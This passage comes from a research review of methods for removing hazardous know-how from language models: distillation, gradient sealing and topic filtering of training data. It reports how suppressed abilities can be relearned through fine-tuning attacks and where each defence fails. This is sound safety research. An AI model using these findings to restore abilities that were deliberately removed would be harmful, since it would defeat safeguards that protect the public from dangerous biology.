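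Jin and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. For know-how, Step 2 has the same weakness as Selective Gradient Masking, because ordinary text about failed experiments trains the experts that stay in the model.

### Training a fresh model on a suppressed one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove abilities instead of facts. They used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model.

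Their first experiment shows why a model's answers are a poor test of what it has lost. The teacher had not been trained on the target material. One student started with the target ability and another with random weights, and both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the target material. The student that had started with the ability regained it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The first student's weights had evidently kept something useful that its outputs did not reveal.

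A developer rarely has a teacher model that never saw the target material. Lee and colleagues therefore used an existing unlearning method to suppress the ability in an ordinary model, then distilled that model into a student with random initial weights. The student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs but receives none of the teacher's weights, which may still contain the suppressed ability.

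In one test they removed multiplication and division from a model with about 300 million weights and kept addition and subtraction. The original model got about 87% of both kinds of question right. The best suppression method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3% and left addition and subtraction at 80%. Over 500 steps of retraining, the suppressed models relearned the lost operations quickly, but the students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results were similar when they removed Korean and kept English.

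Training a new student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβ*N*

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α made the removal harder to reverse, but the repair then needed more computing power. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% of the computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It did less well on WMDP, where Gemma 2 2B became more resistant to retraining but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, which used only a tiny fraction as much text as the model's original training.

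This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer can durably remove one skill and keep a related one. But the multiplication questions used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which allow only 400 pairs, and the division questions reversed those multiplications. A model could memorise them all, so the researchers may have removed memorised answers rather than a method. Korean is a better example of an open-ended ability, but it shares little vocabulary with English.

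Troubleshooting would be harder to isolate than either. If a suppressed teacher model produces nonsense about yoghurt but still gives sensible explanations of why a loaf failed to rise, the student model will learn to diagnose problems with bread, and perhaps with yoghurt too once someone supplies the facts.

### Making a released model resist new learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop people from teaching a forbidden ability to a model they have downloaded. In many models, each MLP neuron has a gate with an input *u*. The gradient that trains the gate is proportional to the slope of the gate's response, which is nearly flat when *u* is very negative. Pushing *u* down therefore slows learning through that gate. The method has three steps:

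1. **Expose.** Briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material.
2. **Localise.** Find the gates whose inputs rose most during that training.
3. **Seal.** Return to the original model and train it to minimise

*L* = *L*_suppress + λ_s *L*_seal + λ_r *L*_retain

*L*_seal = average of max(0, *u* − τ)²

The seal term penalises any selected gate whose input is above the negative threshold τ. The other two terms discourage forbidden answers and preserve normal ones.

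Li and colleagues tested this on facts about invented authors, which no model could have known beforehand. They scored how much of this someone could extract after fine-tuning, counting only models that remained useful. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, sealing reduced the highest score from 50.1% to 27.9%, compared with 30.5% for the best rival defence. But sealing gave Qwen3.5-9B almost no protection when the attacker and defender trained on different facts about the same authors: the score was 98.4% with sealing and 98.5% without.

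On WMDP's biology questions, a sealed model scored 34.1% after 125 steps of retraining, while an undefended model scored 65.4%. RMU was nearly as effective, at 34.8%. An attack of 125 steps is very weak compared with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used.

None of these tests involved a skill. An attacker could try to teach a sealed model troubleshooting with accounts of failures in a harmless field, which might train gates other than the sealed ones. Sealing more gates could prevent this, but it might also stop legitimate users from teaching the model harmless biology. Li and colleagues checked that sealed models could still learn economics, but economics is too different from biology to show whether sealing has this effect.

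### Whether a topic filter can keep out a procedure

All these methods depend on someone identifying the target material, usually by its topic. That creates a difficulty for know-how that does not arise for a rare fact:

1. Models learn a method largely from many documents that each show a similar method in use.
2. Many of those documents are about harmless subjects.
3. A filter for dangerous topics leaves the harmless documents in.
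4. A model trained on the filtered data can therefore still learn the method.

The influence study by Ruis and colleagues supports the first premise, though only for simple mathematics. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rest of the argument with a model that learns to classify shapes. If a developer deletes two circles and a star from the training data and retrains, the model still recognises circles because many others remain, but it gets the star wrong because the data contained few stars. By analogy, deleting a few documents would remove a rare fact but not a common method, which many other documents still contain.

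Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a behaviour completely, so that the resulting model matches one that never saw an example of it. When the behaviour is using a method, it is hard to decide what counts as an example. A page about a failed sourdough starter explains how to check whether a culture is alive, and the same check is used to diagnose runny yoghurt. If such pages count, a filter on the training data would have to remove a large share of the practical advice on the internet.

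A model can learn a skill from a small amount of relevant training text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short French phrases in some of its English training documents.

The best measurement of how much carries over from harmless data comes from protein models rather than language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between their predictions for viral proteins and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 with viral proteins in the training data and by 0.071 without them. Harmless proteins therefore accounted for about 36% of the improvement (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, models trained without viral proteins achieved 99%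 of the improvement seen in models trained with them.

This is only an analogy, because a protein model does not follow procedures. It suggests that a model can learn a substantial part of an ability in a filtered domain from harmless data, but also that a topic filter can remove more than half of that ability.

### Whether general method is enough to cause harm

One reply is that a general method may help little without detailed knowledge of the domain. As the mixed view predicts, a model that knows nothing about yoghurt starters might never suspect one. Results from the protein models partly support this reply. At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of stability, perhaps because stability depends more on chemistry that all proteins share.

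However, a user can supply missing details, and filtered models can read them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if hazardous information is easy to search for, people could find it without the model, so the model probably gives them little uplift. This is convincing for facts but less so for know-how, because a search engine cannot diagnose a failed attempt. Their argument is strongest for procedures that fail in undocumented ways, because users cannot paste in details that nobody has written down.

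An experiment on yoghurt could test both sides. Researchers would train three models from scratch on equal amounts of text:

- The unfiltered model sees everything.
- The topic-filtered model sees no text about yoghurt.
- The method-filtered model also sees no accounts of people diagnosing failures in cheese, bread or other practical subjects.

All three models would then diagnose new failed batches of yoghurt with no notes, with a recipe, and with a full handbook. If the topic-filtered model matched the unfiltered one when both had the handbook, the filter would have removed little except facts that a user could restore. If it still did worse, the unfiltered model must have learned something from the yoghurt pages that the handbook did not supply, and the filter would offer more protection. The method-filtered model's results would show whether the remaining ability came from the harmless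 accounts. The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to diagnose failures at all.

Tracing an ability back to its training data would take fewer resources. *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned a strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazardous biology from WMDP, and estimated how much each token contributed to its test performance. Leaving out tokens chosen by these estimates raised the model's test error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. The test was multiple-choice, but researchers could apply the same technique to written diagnoses and include pages about bread and cheese in the training data. They could then estimate whether those pages contribute to the diagnoses, and check by retraining without them.

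Neither experiment would settle how much harm a filtered model could do, because a beginner has to find the right notes before pasting them in. Filtering would be a weak defence if the model can diagnose a failed batch from a recipe alone, but it could still stop many beginners if the model needs a handbook that only specialists know about.
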